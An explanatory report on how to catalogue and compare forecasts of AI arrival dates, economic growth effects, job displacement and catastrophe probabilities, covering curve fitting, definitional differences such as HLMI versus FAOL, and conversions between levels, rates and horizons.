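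The common format also affected which forecasts Epoch AI included. Its team chose ones they could easily summarise as probabilities, and left out Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast because it came with less explanation. But a common format makes errors easier to spot. The row for shifts in economic growth can't be right as printed, because it gives a 10% probability by 2042 but only 8% by 2050, and the probability that something has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later.

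### Fitting a curve to two points

Most of the ten sources did not give all six numbers, so Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to the points each source did give and read the missing values off the curve. AI Impacts had used the same procedure for its 2022 survey.

The gamma distribution is a family of curves for waiting times. If x is the number of years after some starting date, the density is

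f(x) = x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k), for x > 0.

The density shows how the probability is spread over the years. The shape, k, sets the curve's form, and the scale, θ, stretches it along the time axis. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. When k is a whole number, the curve describes the wait for the k-th breakthrough if breakthroughs happen at random, on average once every θ years. The density rises to a peak and then falls if k is above 1, and falls from the start if k is below 1.

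Let G(x; k, θ) be the area under the density from 0 to x, which is the probability that AI has arrived within x years. Suppose the curve starts in year t₀ and a forecaster gives probability p₁ by year t₁ and p₂ by year t₂. The fit has to solve two equations:

G(t₁ − t₀; k, θ) = p₁

G(t₂ − t₀; k, θ) = p₂

The curve has two unknowns, k and θ, so two points determine it. Changing θ stretches both waiting times by the same factor, so their ratio depends only on k. Once k is known, either waiting time gives θ. There is no general formula for k and θ, but a computer can find them quickly.

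A third point usually won't lie on the curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines this problem in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where each respondent gave three points. When a gamma curve could not match all three, it often matched two closely and fit the third poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put that chance at 99.98%.

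This happened because the analysts minimised the squared differences between probabilities, which treats a move from 90% to nearly 100% as no worse than a move from 50% to 60%, even though the first removes almost all the remaining doubt. A measure called log loss penalises such errors more heavily, and Adamczewski found that it avoided the worst fits. Curves that pass through all three points avoid the problem entirely.

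None of this made much difference to the survey's overall result, which averaged hundreds of people's answers, because most of the individual fits were acceptable. Poor fits matter more in a table where each row is a single forecast and readers look at the rows one by one.

### The Karnofsky row

In August 2021, Karnofsky gave three probabilities for transformative AI: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted its curve to the last two and ignored the first. If the curve starts in 2022 and two thirds becomes 0.67, the equations are

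G(38; k, θ) = 0.50

G(78; k, θ) = 0.67

The solution is k ≈ 0.52 and θ ≈ 157 years, which reproduces Epoch AI's whole row, including the 24% by 2030. Since k is below 1, the curve is steepest at the start. It gives about an 8% chance in the first year and 31% by 2036.

The curve's 31% is consistent with Karnofsky's "more than 10%", but someone who thought the chance was nearly one in three would be unlikely to describe it that way. In the same essay, Karnofsky says the steady growth of the world economy is a reason to be sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier, yet the curve reaches 10% in 2024.

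Epoch AI warns that its extrapolations have "an important subjective component" and that it expects them to misrepresent forecasters' beliefs in some important ways. It repeats the warning beside Karnofsky's forecast, where it also says that it ignored the figure for 2036.

Fitting other curves to the same statement gives different results. The table below compares the gamma curve with two other common two-parameter curves, the Weibull and the log-normal. Engineers use the Weibull for the time until a part fails. In the log-normal, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The table also shows a gamma curve fitted to Karnofsky's first two points, and straight lines drawn through all three. All the curves and lines start in 2022, and the last two rows use exactly 10% for "more than 10%".

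| Method | By 2030 | By 2036 | By 2100 | 10% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, fitted to 2060 and 2100 | 24% | 31% | 67% | 2024 | 2241 |
| Weibull, fitted to 2060 and 2100 | 22% | 30% | 67% | 2025 | 2261 |
| Log-normal, fitted to 2060 and 2100 | 17% | 27% | 67% | 2027 | 2331 |
| Gamma, fitted to 2036 and 2060 | 3% | 10% | 89% | 2036 | 2103 |
| Straight lines through all three | 6% | 10% | 67% | 2036 | None |

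The choice of points matters more here than the choice of curve. The three curves fitted to 2060 and 2100 give a probability of between 17% and 24% by 2030. Fitting the gamma curve to 2036 and 2060 instead cuts the 2030 probability to 3%, but raises the probability by 2100 to 89%, far above Karnofsky's two thirds. The straight lines match all three of his statements, but they imply that the rate of increase changes abruptly in 2036 and 2060, which is implausible.

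Treating "more than 10%" as 10% makes the early probabilities about as low as Karnofsky's wording allows, so 3% and 6% may be too low. Still, 24% is a poor guess at what he believed about 2030, and leaving that cell blank would have been more accurate.

### Forecasters who think AI may never arrive

Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, which causes trouble when a forecaster thinks that AI may never arrive. Two of the eight forecasters at Samotsvety gave no 90% date. They put the chance that AGI would ever arrive at between 80% and 90%, because a catastrophe might prevent it. Their own group's averages and Epoch AI's refitted figures treat this differently:

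| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety's averages | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| Epoch AI's refitted figures | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |

Samotsvety's 90% date of 2164 is the average for the six people who gave a year and leaves out the two who thought the probability would never reach 90%. Epoch AI fitted a curve to each person's forecast and then combined the curves, which gives everyone a 90% date, even those who thought there wasn't one. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median of the eight answers is 2225.

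David Atkinson, who did the refitting, described the two sets of results as "pretty similar", and for 2030 and 2050 they are. But the refitted 10% date is 2024, and the earliest that any of the eight forecasters gave was 2025. At least one fitted curve must have departed from what its forecaster wrote, because combining forecasts can't produce a probability outside the range of the individual ones.

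A similar problem can arise without any curve fitting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel for the chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it does. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. A cataloguer might enter 2050 as the median date, but it depends on the event happening at all. The overall chance by 2050 is roughly

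0.8 × 50% = 40%.

The experts' 75% date, on the same condition, was 2065, so the overall chance by then is about 60%. A straight line between the two points puts the unconditional median date at around 2057. This is approximate, because the product of the two medians isn't exactly the median of the experts' individual products.

### Asking for a year or a probability

A cataloguer can use a curve to convert dates into probabilities and back, but this assumes that people answer questions about the two consistently, and they don't. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked half its respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a given probability of existing, and the other half for the probability that it would exist by a given year.

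In the figures Adamczewski reports, the median respondent in the first group gave 20 years for a 50% chance. The median respondent in the second group gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The form of the question therefore moved the median date by 20 years, about as much as the choice of rule moved the mean in the MIRI dataset. Nobody can tell from these answers which form comes closer to what people expect, so a catalogue should at least record which form each forecaster answered.

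### What to store

The practical rule is to store the original wording, the stated numbers and the inferred numbers in separate fields, with the date of the statement. For Karnofsky's forecast, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of statement | 17 August 2021 |
| Original wording | "more than a 10% chance" by 2036; "a ~50% chance" by 2060; "a ~2/3 chance" by 2100 |
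| Stated numbers | >10% by 2036; about 50% by 2060; about 67% by 2100 |
| Inferred numbers | 24% by 2030; 44% by 2050; 10% date 2024; 90% date 2241 |
| Method of inference | Gamma curve fitted to 2060 and 2100, starting in 2022, after Epoch AI |

The ">" in a forecast of ">10%" needs its own column or a text field, because a spreadsheet that accepts only numbers will record the forecast as 10%. Formatting is also an unsafe way to mark inferred numbers. Epoch AI prints its interpolated values in italics, but the italics disappear when someone copies the table as plain text. Readers of the copy can't tell that Karnofsky's 24% was interpolated and not a figure he gave himself.

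A catalogue should record the exact date of each statement. Without it, "within 100 years" can't be converted to a calendar year, and rounding the date can put a forecast in the wrong period. FutureSearch groups forecasts into four dates to keep its chart readable, so some updates from January 2026 appear under "late 2025". This matters because the direction of updates changed around then. FutureSearch names five forecasters who moved to later dates during 2025 and one who moved to an earlier date, whereas everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

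## Reconciling definitions of the predicted event

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. The median date was 2042 when the question was about tasks (HLMI) and 2098 when it was about occupations (FAOL). This change in wording moved the median by 56 years, while the dates on FutureSearch's chart of named forecasters span only 20 years, from 2026 to 2046.

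AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

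### Tasks and occupations

The definitions of HLMI and FAOL are almost identical, except that HLMI covers every task and FAOL covers every occupation. Both exclude jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The gap has appeared in every round of the survey. For the 2016 round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put FAOL 122 years away.

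| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates are in the wrong order. Call H(t) the probability that HLMI is feasible by year t, and F(t) the probability that full automation is. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so

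F(t) ≥ H(t) for every year t.

The median date for FAOL should then be no later than the one for HLMI.

No individual respondent broke this rule, because different people answered the two questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL in the 2023 round. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, confirms that participants got either one question or the other. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says the questions were assigned at random. The two groups should therefore hold similar views, so a gap of decades between their answers must come mainly from the questions.

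The form of the question matters as well: asking for a probability instead of a year pushes back the date for FAOL, as it does for HLMI. Adamczewski lists the median answers in 2023 before any curve fitting:

| | Asked for a year | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

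For FAOL, a straight line between the first two answers in the "year" column gives about a 23% chance within 50 years. People asked directly for that probability said 10%. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the HLMI answers and found a median of 17 years with one form of the question and 34 with the other. That 17-year difference is large, but it is only about a quarter of the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL.

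### Different events or inconsistent answers?

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they offer several possible explanations. One is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", so respondents to the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or other disasters.

This can't plausibly explain the whole gap. In Adamczewski's recalculation of the 2023 results, the chance of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, by which time the chance of HLMI is already above 50%. Let d be the chance of a disruption before 2051 that is serious enough to matter. If disruption were the only difference between the questions, then

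0.20 ≥ (1 − d) × 0.50, so d ≥ 0.60.

Researchers would have to think that a major disruption to science by mid-century was more likely than not.

Another explanation is that people imagine physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. The survey gives some evidence against this. Before answering the FAOL question, people named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common categories were computer and mathematical work (91 answers) and the sciences (77), where few of the jobs depend on manual skill.

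Naming that occupation may have led respondents to give later dates. Before answering the FAOL question, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then tried to think of an occupation that would be harder to automate. They therefore had a hard case in mind when estimating the date for "every occupation", which depends on the hardest one. The HLMI question also uses the word "every", but nothing prompted its respondents to look for the hardest task.

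Respondents may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi suggests that they might expect humans to bar AI from at least one job, which would delay FAOL indefinitely in practice without affecting its feasibility. Even specialists such as Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, which contradicts the question's wording.

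The definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) describe nearly the same event, but respondents probably pictured different events when answering the two questions. A cataloguer should keep the two dates in separate columns, with the full wording of each question, and should not read the 56-year gap as a forecast of the time between HLMI and FAOL.

Adamczewski prefers to treat the HLMI and FAOL questions as two framings of one question. Giving them equal weight produces a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski argues that readers will remember only one number anyway, and at present it is usually the earlier one. Of 20 works citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for either event; six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Adamczewski also points out that the survey's own reports already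 combine the two forms of question, so objecting to any mixing of framings would rule out the familiar 2047 as well. This is a fair argument about headlines, but in a catalogue, 2073 alone would hide the most important fact about the answers, which is how easily they change with the framing.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

A cataloguer can use Sarma and colleagues' three stages (capability, deployment and societal transformation) to sort definitions before comparing dates.

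The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition describes a capability, since it doesn't require any company to lay anyone off, but outsiders can't observe that capability directly.

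Scott Alexander gives separate forecasts for capability and deployment in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. The "diffusion gap" is the time from AGI until AI actually does at least half of those jobs. It includes the time needed to release the AI, get past regulation, and train it for particular uses.

| Definition | What has to be true | Stage |
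|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would give up its human software engineers before its AI | Capability, in one occupation |
| Metaculus's "weak" and "strong" AGI | An AI meets listed thresholds, which in some versions include robotics | Capability |
| Alexander's AGI | AI could do 90% of knowledge work jobs | Capability |
| HLMI | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply | Capability |
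| FAOL | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Capability by its wording, deployment according to Sarma and colleagues |
| Transformative AI | AI has changed the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Societal transformation |

Most of these definitions belong to the capability stage, so a policymaker who wants to know when offices will change will mostly find dates for when AI will be capable of changing them. The only clear forecast of deployment here is the end of Alexander's diffusion gap.

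Definitions within one stage can still differ widely. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Neither date conflicts with the survey's date of 2042 for HLMI, because HLMI covers every task, not just those in software engineering.

The same forecasters may also switch from one capability to another. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still forecast the Automated Coder, with slightly earlier dates than before. By November, Lifland and colleagues were leading with the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which would replace a company's human researchers, and expected it in 2027. A catalogue that filed everything under "AGI" would show Lifland moving from mid-2030 in April to 2027 in November. Replacing researchers is arguably harder than replacing coders, so the real change was probably larger.

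The stages also don't have to finish in order. Alexander sees a 50% chance that AI will outdo the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of AGI, and a 50% chance that the diffusion gap will be under ten years. If these estimates are right, much stronger AI will probably exist before companies finish adopting the weaker kind.

### Accepting near matches

The easiest way to harmonise definitions is to treat similar ones as comparable. FutureSearch does this in its tracker, which includes forecasters who have published at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals, using similar definitions of AGI. The chart's 15 entries include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself.

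FutureSearch's chart uses the common definition "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". FutureSearch admits that applying this to some of the forecasters is "a bit of a stretch", and says it included everyone it judged close enough to be informative. It doesn't identify the doubtful cases on the chart. Metaculus could be one of them, because some of its AGI criteria include robotics, which "purely cognitive labor" excludes.

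Accepting near matches adds an error of unknown size to every comparison between forecasters. If one forecaster's median is 2030 and another's is 2033, they could disagree about the timing or mean different things by AGI.

Differences in definition affect comparisons of how forecasts change over time less than comparisons of the dates themselves. Suppose that a forecaster's definition is stricter than the common one and always adds three years to the date. A move from 2036 to 2032 on that definition is a move from 2033 to 2029 on the common one, so the change is four years on both. This only works if the forecaster keeps the same definition, so a catalogue should copy the definition again with each update.

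The direction of the updates is therefore the best-supported part of FutureSearch's chart. Most forecasters, though not Tamay Besiroglu, moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025. Five moved to later dates during 2025 (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community), while Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier one. Forecasts shifted back towards earlier dates in early 2026, though the chart's rounding makes the timing of both the 2025 and 2026 shifts approximate.

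FutureSearch links each turn to the companies prominent at the time: OpenAI, then xAI, Meta and Google, then Anthropic. With only three periods, many other explanations would fit equally well. FutureSearch also observes, more usefully, that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next update, because if they expect to move their date earlier next quarter, they already have a reason to move it now.

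The tracker includes only people who publish precise forecasts, and others in the field may have changed their views differently. FutureSearch notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do rarely update them.

### Asking everyone the same question

A cataloguer can avoid guessing which forecasts describe the same event by giving every forecaster the same definition. AI Impacts has used almost identical questions since 2016, so it can report that the predicted date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2042 without having to guess whether the definition had changed.

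Asking new questions is expensive. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, and mentions paying about 2,000 people $50 each, or roughly $100,000. It also sends individual invitations and repeated reminders, but only 15% of the people it contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. New questions also can't recover what someone meant in 2015, so older forecasts still need one of the other methods.

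People can interpret the same wording differently. AI Impacts had tested its questions and told everyone to think about feasibility, but some people may still have answered about adoption. It would help to ask people who give a date for HLMI whether there would still be an occupation that machines couldn't do in that year, and which one.

### Adding a lag

The remaining method is to convert a date for one event into a date for another by estimating the time between them. Alexander's forecasts make this possible, because they cover both AGI and the gap that follows it:

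| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by | 2027 | 2034 | 2045 |
| Diffusion gap is less than | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |

Alexander gives no 75% figure for the gap, on the grounds that other changes would have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. The ten-year median is a rough guess based on personal computers, which took about 20 years to spread through workplaces after becoming useful for most jobs. AI has spread faster so far.

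To find when AI will do half of knowledge work jobs, it is tempting to add the medians: 2034 + 10 = 2044. The following calculation shows why that is wrong. Divide each forecast into four equally likely parts and choose one value to stand for each part. For AGI the values could be 2027, 2030, 2039 and 2060. For the gap they could be 1, 6, 17 and 60 years. The last two gaps are assumptions, chosen only to be longer than Alexander's median. If the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, all 16 combinations are equally likely:

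| AGI arrives in | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 6 years | Gap of 17 years | Gap of 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | 2033 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 2030 | 2031 | 2036 | 2047 | 2090 |
| 2039 | 2040 | 2045 | 2056 | 2099 |
| 2060 | 2061 | 2066 | 2077 | 2120 |

Only 6 of the 16 dates are 2044 or earlier, which gives a probability of about 38%. The eighth-earliest date is 2047 and the ninth is 2056, so the median lies between them.

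Adding medians fails here because both forecasts are lopsided. AGI can come at most seven years before its median date, but it can come 26 years after it. The gap can be nine years shorter than its median or 50 years longer. An early AGI date or a short gap therefore rarely offsets a long delay in the other. If both forecasts were symmetrical and independent, the medians would add correctly.

Adding the early dates is a worse mistake. The two 25% figures give 2027 + 3 = 2030, but AI would be doing half of these jobs by then only if AGI arrived unusually early and diffusion was unusually fast. That happens in one of the table's 16 cases, or about 6%.

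The size of the correction depends on the missing part of Alexander's forecast. If the longer gaps are 12 and 20 years instead of 17 and 60, the median falls between 2045 and 2047, only slightly later than the simple sum.

The median date also depends on whether the gap is related to the date of AGI. If earlier AGI always meant a shorter gap, half of all cases would have AGI by 2034 and a gap of under ten years, and the other half would have later AGI and a longer gap, so the median would be exactly 2044. Alexander's reasoning suggests some such connection, because AI that rapidly improves itself would bring AGI forward and could also organise its own adoption. Alexander's numbers are therefore best read as a median between 2044 and the early 2050s, which a catalogue should mark as inferred.

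A lag also reflects its author's opinions. Adding Alexander's diffusion gap to Kokotajlo's forecast would give a date that neither of them has endorsed, and Kokotajlo may expect AI to spread much faster. The AI Impacts survey has dates from hundreds of researchers for both HLMI and FAOL, so its lag doesn't depend on one person's opinions, but it conflicts with the survey's own definitions. Under those definitions, machines that can do every task can already do every occupation, so the lag should be about zero. Adding 56 years to an HLMI date would therefore predict how researchers might answer the FAOL question, not when full automation will be possible.

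## Comparing forecasts of economic effects and catastrophe

In 2023, Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI would raise world gross domestic product (GDP) by 7% over ten years and add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, quotes both figures in a catalogue of 14 growth forecasts. Spread over ten years, the 7% comes to about 0.68 percentage points a year, less than half the productivity figure. The two forecasts are compatible because one is for the world's total output and the other is for US output per hour of work.

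Forecasts of effects are harder to align than dates. Two people who agree on the definition of AGI can at least compare years. Two people who forecast "the effect on growth" may still differ in five ways, and a catalogue needs a field for each:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Quantity | GDP, labour productivity, total factor productivity, jobs or deaths |
| Unit | A change in level, a yearly rate, a sum of money or a probability |
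| Horizon | The first and last year |
| Baseline | What the author expects without AI, and whether the figure includes it |
| Region | One country, a group of countries or the world |

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. It usually rises less than labour productivity, because better technology also leads firms to buy more equipment for each worker. *Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 OECD working paper, forecasts that AI will add 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, or 0.4–0.9 points to labour productivity growth. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, by the same economists (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), puts the TFP effect at up to 0.9 points. A catalogue that recorded only "up to 0.9" for both papers would show no change, although the top TFP figure rose by half.

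Adding a forecast of AI's effects to a baseline that already includes AI counts some of the effect twice. The US Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 projection, for example, already includes 0.1 points a year of extra TFP growth from AI, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. Estimates also differ by region. In a talk announced by MS2Discovery, the economist Jonathan Haskel puts AI's boost to labour productivity at up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, using the same method for both.

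### From a level to a yearly rate

If AI raises the level of GDP by a fraction L over n years, the equivalent yearly rate is

r = (1 + L)^(1/n) − 1.

A 7% gain over ten years works out to 1.07^(1/10) − 1 = 0.0068, or about 0.68 percentage points a year. Simple division gives 0.70, which is close enough here, but the error increases with larger gains. For a 32.4% gain over six years, division gives 5.4 points a year and the compound formula gives 4.8.

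The yearly rate needs an end date, because a reader who extends 0.68 points a year from ten years to thirty turns a 7% gain into a 22.5% gain that nobody forecast.

The same forecast can also give different average annual rates over different horizons. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) expects AI to raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035, almost 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075, relative to a future without AI. Averaged from 2025, these gains add about 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. All three averages are below the peak of 0.2 points that Arnon expects in 2032, before firms run out of new ways to use the technology.

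### Growth forecasts from low to very high

Arnon's forecast is among the lowest recent ones. It leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation, which are the main reasons others expect larger economic effects.

The economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) expect US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in 2025–2029. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth of 4–5% a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10–15 years, and growth above 10% extremely unlikely.

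Two much higher figures are not their authors' predictions. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the US economy up to 2030. Qazinform's *AI could boost U.S. GDP by up to 32% by 2030* reports that they call none of the scenarios a forecast and give no probabilities. On its default settings, Epoch AI's GATE model produces world output growth of 30% a year by 2035, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he doesn't personally predict that rate for the United States over the next ten years.

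In this table, a plus sign marks an effect that the source attributes to AI. Figures without one are total growth, including growth that would have happened without AI.

| Source | Region and period | Productivity, cumulative | Productivity, annual | GDP, cumulative | GDP, annual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnon | US, to 2035 | +1.5% | Peak of +0.2 points | +1.5% | Not given |
| Filippucci and colleagues | US, next decade | Not given | Up to +0.9 points | Not given | Not given |
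| Karger and colleagues, economists | US, 2025–2029 | Not given | 1.2% | Not given | 2.5% |
| Moll and Imas | Advanced economies, next 10–15 years | Not given | Not given | Not given | 4–5% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | US, to 2030 | +13.4% | Not given | +32.4% | 15.4% in the last year |
| GATE model | World, by 2035 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 30% |

All the productivity figures are for TFP. Productivity and GDP need separate columns because they can differ widely within one scenario. In the extreme scenario, one is more than twice the other. That scenario's 32.4% gain over six years averages 4.8 points a year, but growth in the final year is 13.4 points above the 2% that the model assumes without AI.

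Subtracting a baseline makes the GDP figures more comparable. The surveyed economists' 2.5% is about half a point above most official and private forecasts, but attributing that half point to AI is an inference, because the economists gave no figure for growth without AI. If growth without AI is about 2% in rich countries and 3% worldwide, Moll and Imas expect AI to add 2–3 points, and GATE's figure implies an extra 27. Arnon's forecast converts to 0.15 points. GATE's figure is still about 180 times as large, but it comes from a model run that GATE's lead author doesn't endorse as a forecast.

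### How catalogues mix the columns

Cunningham's catalogue puts different measures of growth in one column, "Annual Excess Growth". The economist Daron Acemoglu's +0.07% from 2024 is extra growth in total factor productivity, and Goldman's +1.5% is extra growth in labour productivity. The +18% from a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh and GATE's +30% are total growth rates, not excess growth. Readers can discover these differences because Cunningham quotes most of the sources at length below the table.

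AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) applies rates like these to US GDP, including GATE's rate, which is for the whole world. The resulting gap of nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035 depends heavily on how long the highest rate lasts. The phrase "30% growth by 2035" could mean growth of 30% in each of ten years, which would make the economy 13.8 times as large, or growth that climbs steadily from 3% in the first year to 30% in the tenth, which would make it 4.5 times as large.

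Secondary sources can also misreport estimates. Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* gives two: 0.8–1.3 percentage points a year of productivity growth, by analogy with electricity and computers, and a median of 0.68 points of total factor productivity (TFP) growth, from a formula. Cunningham merges them into a single range of 0.68–1.3. Karger and colleagues cite the paper for 0.5–1.3 points of TFP growth. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists it at 0.2–0.4, lower than any figure in the paper's own summary. Some discrepancies may arise because the original paper exists in several versions. Acemoglu's upper limit on the ten-year TFP gain is 0.71% in the text Cunningham quotes and 0.66% in the abstract reproduced by The Living Library.

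People soon repeat numbers from scenarios without their conditions. A month after the Korinek paper came out, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting of the IMF and World Bank that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* mentions the extreme scenario in its headline, but explains only several paragraphs later that the figure is not a prediction. The figure also means little unless readers can compare it with the model's 2030 GDP without AI, which works out to about $33.5 trillion.

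### Exposed, automatable and displaced

Forecasts about jobs often use three words that sound like degrees of the same thing.

| Term | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 42% of US jobs (Arnon) | Jobs in which AI could do at least half of the activities |
| Automatable | About 1% of US jobs (Arnon) | Jobs that AI could do entirely, without significant human oversight |
| Displaced | 21.5% of US jobs in cognitive occupations (Korinek and colleagues) | The fall in employment from mid-2026 to 2030 in the extreme scenario |

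These figures are compatible, because an employer can cut staff when AI does part of everyone's work, and because the extreme scenario assumes much stronger AI than the tools Arnon assessed. Putting them in a single column headed "jobs affected" would make it look as if AI displaces far more people than it can replace.

The share of jobs counted as "exposed" depends heavily on the threshold. Arnon finds no potential for automation in 29% of jobs, so 71% are exposed if any automatable activity counts. The share falls to 42% if half of a job's activities must be automatable, and to 1% if all of them must be. Exposure also doesn't measure whether automation would be profitable. Arnon assumes that firms will eventually automate only 23% of exposed tasks, but this is a share of tasks and can't be compared with a share of jobs.

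Figures for the same scenario can also differ because they use different denominators. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and almost half of cognitive work according to Qazinform. Both figures can be right because the model's cognitive occupations make up 62.4% of US employment.

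Displaced workers don't necessarily become unemployed, either. In the scenario, a 21.5% fall in cognitive jobs is a loss of about 13% of all jobs, but unemployment rises by only 8 points, from 3.8% to 11.9%, because some people find other work. People can also leave the labour force. The economists in the Karger survey expect that if AI advances rapidly, unemployment will be just 6% in 2050, but the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) will fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55%. A catalogue that recorded only unemployment would make this look like a forecast of very little change.

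The survey's headline figure of 10 million lost jobs comes from forecasts of the labour force participation rate. The economists' median forecast for 2050 is 59.2% if AI advances slowly and 55.0% if it advances rapidly. Among about 270 million adults, that 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million. The figure counts people who have left the labour force, and it is inferred from the two medians rather than stated directly by any economist.

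### Probabilities of catastrophe

Forecasts of catastrophe are usually probabilities, which depend mostly on the time horizon and the event being forecast. The best-known figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other, as Hadshar describes in a summary written with the institute. They stopped updating their forecasts a month before the release of ChatGPT. Globaia's *How It Could Go* reports that superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%.

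Globaia converts these into yearly risks so that readers can compare them with safety limits for dams. If P is the probability over n years and p is a constant yearly probability, then

1 − P = (1 − p)^n.

Spread over 75 years, the superforecasters' estimate is about 1 in 20,000 a year and the experts' is about 1 in 2,500. Globaia's limit for a single dam is 1 in 10,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the forecasters didn't assume a constant rate. At a constant rate, 3% by 2100 means about 1% by 2050. But someone who thinks the danger will be concentrated in the 2040s could give 3% for both dates, and someone who expects no dangerous AI before 2060 could give zero for 2050, so a cataloguer shouldn't derive a 2050 figure from a 2100 forecast.

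A more recent figure has no horizon at all. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. According to Globaia, that is double the figure from the 2023 survey. The question set no date, so the formula has no n, and the result depends on what the cataloguer puts there:

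| If the 10% covers the next | Constant yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 1 in 190 |
| 75 years | 1 in 710 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 9,500 |

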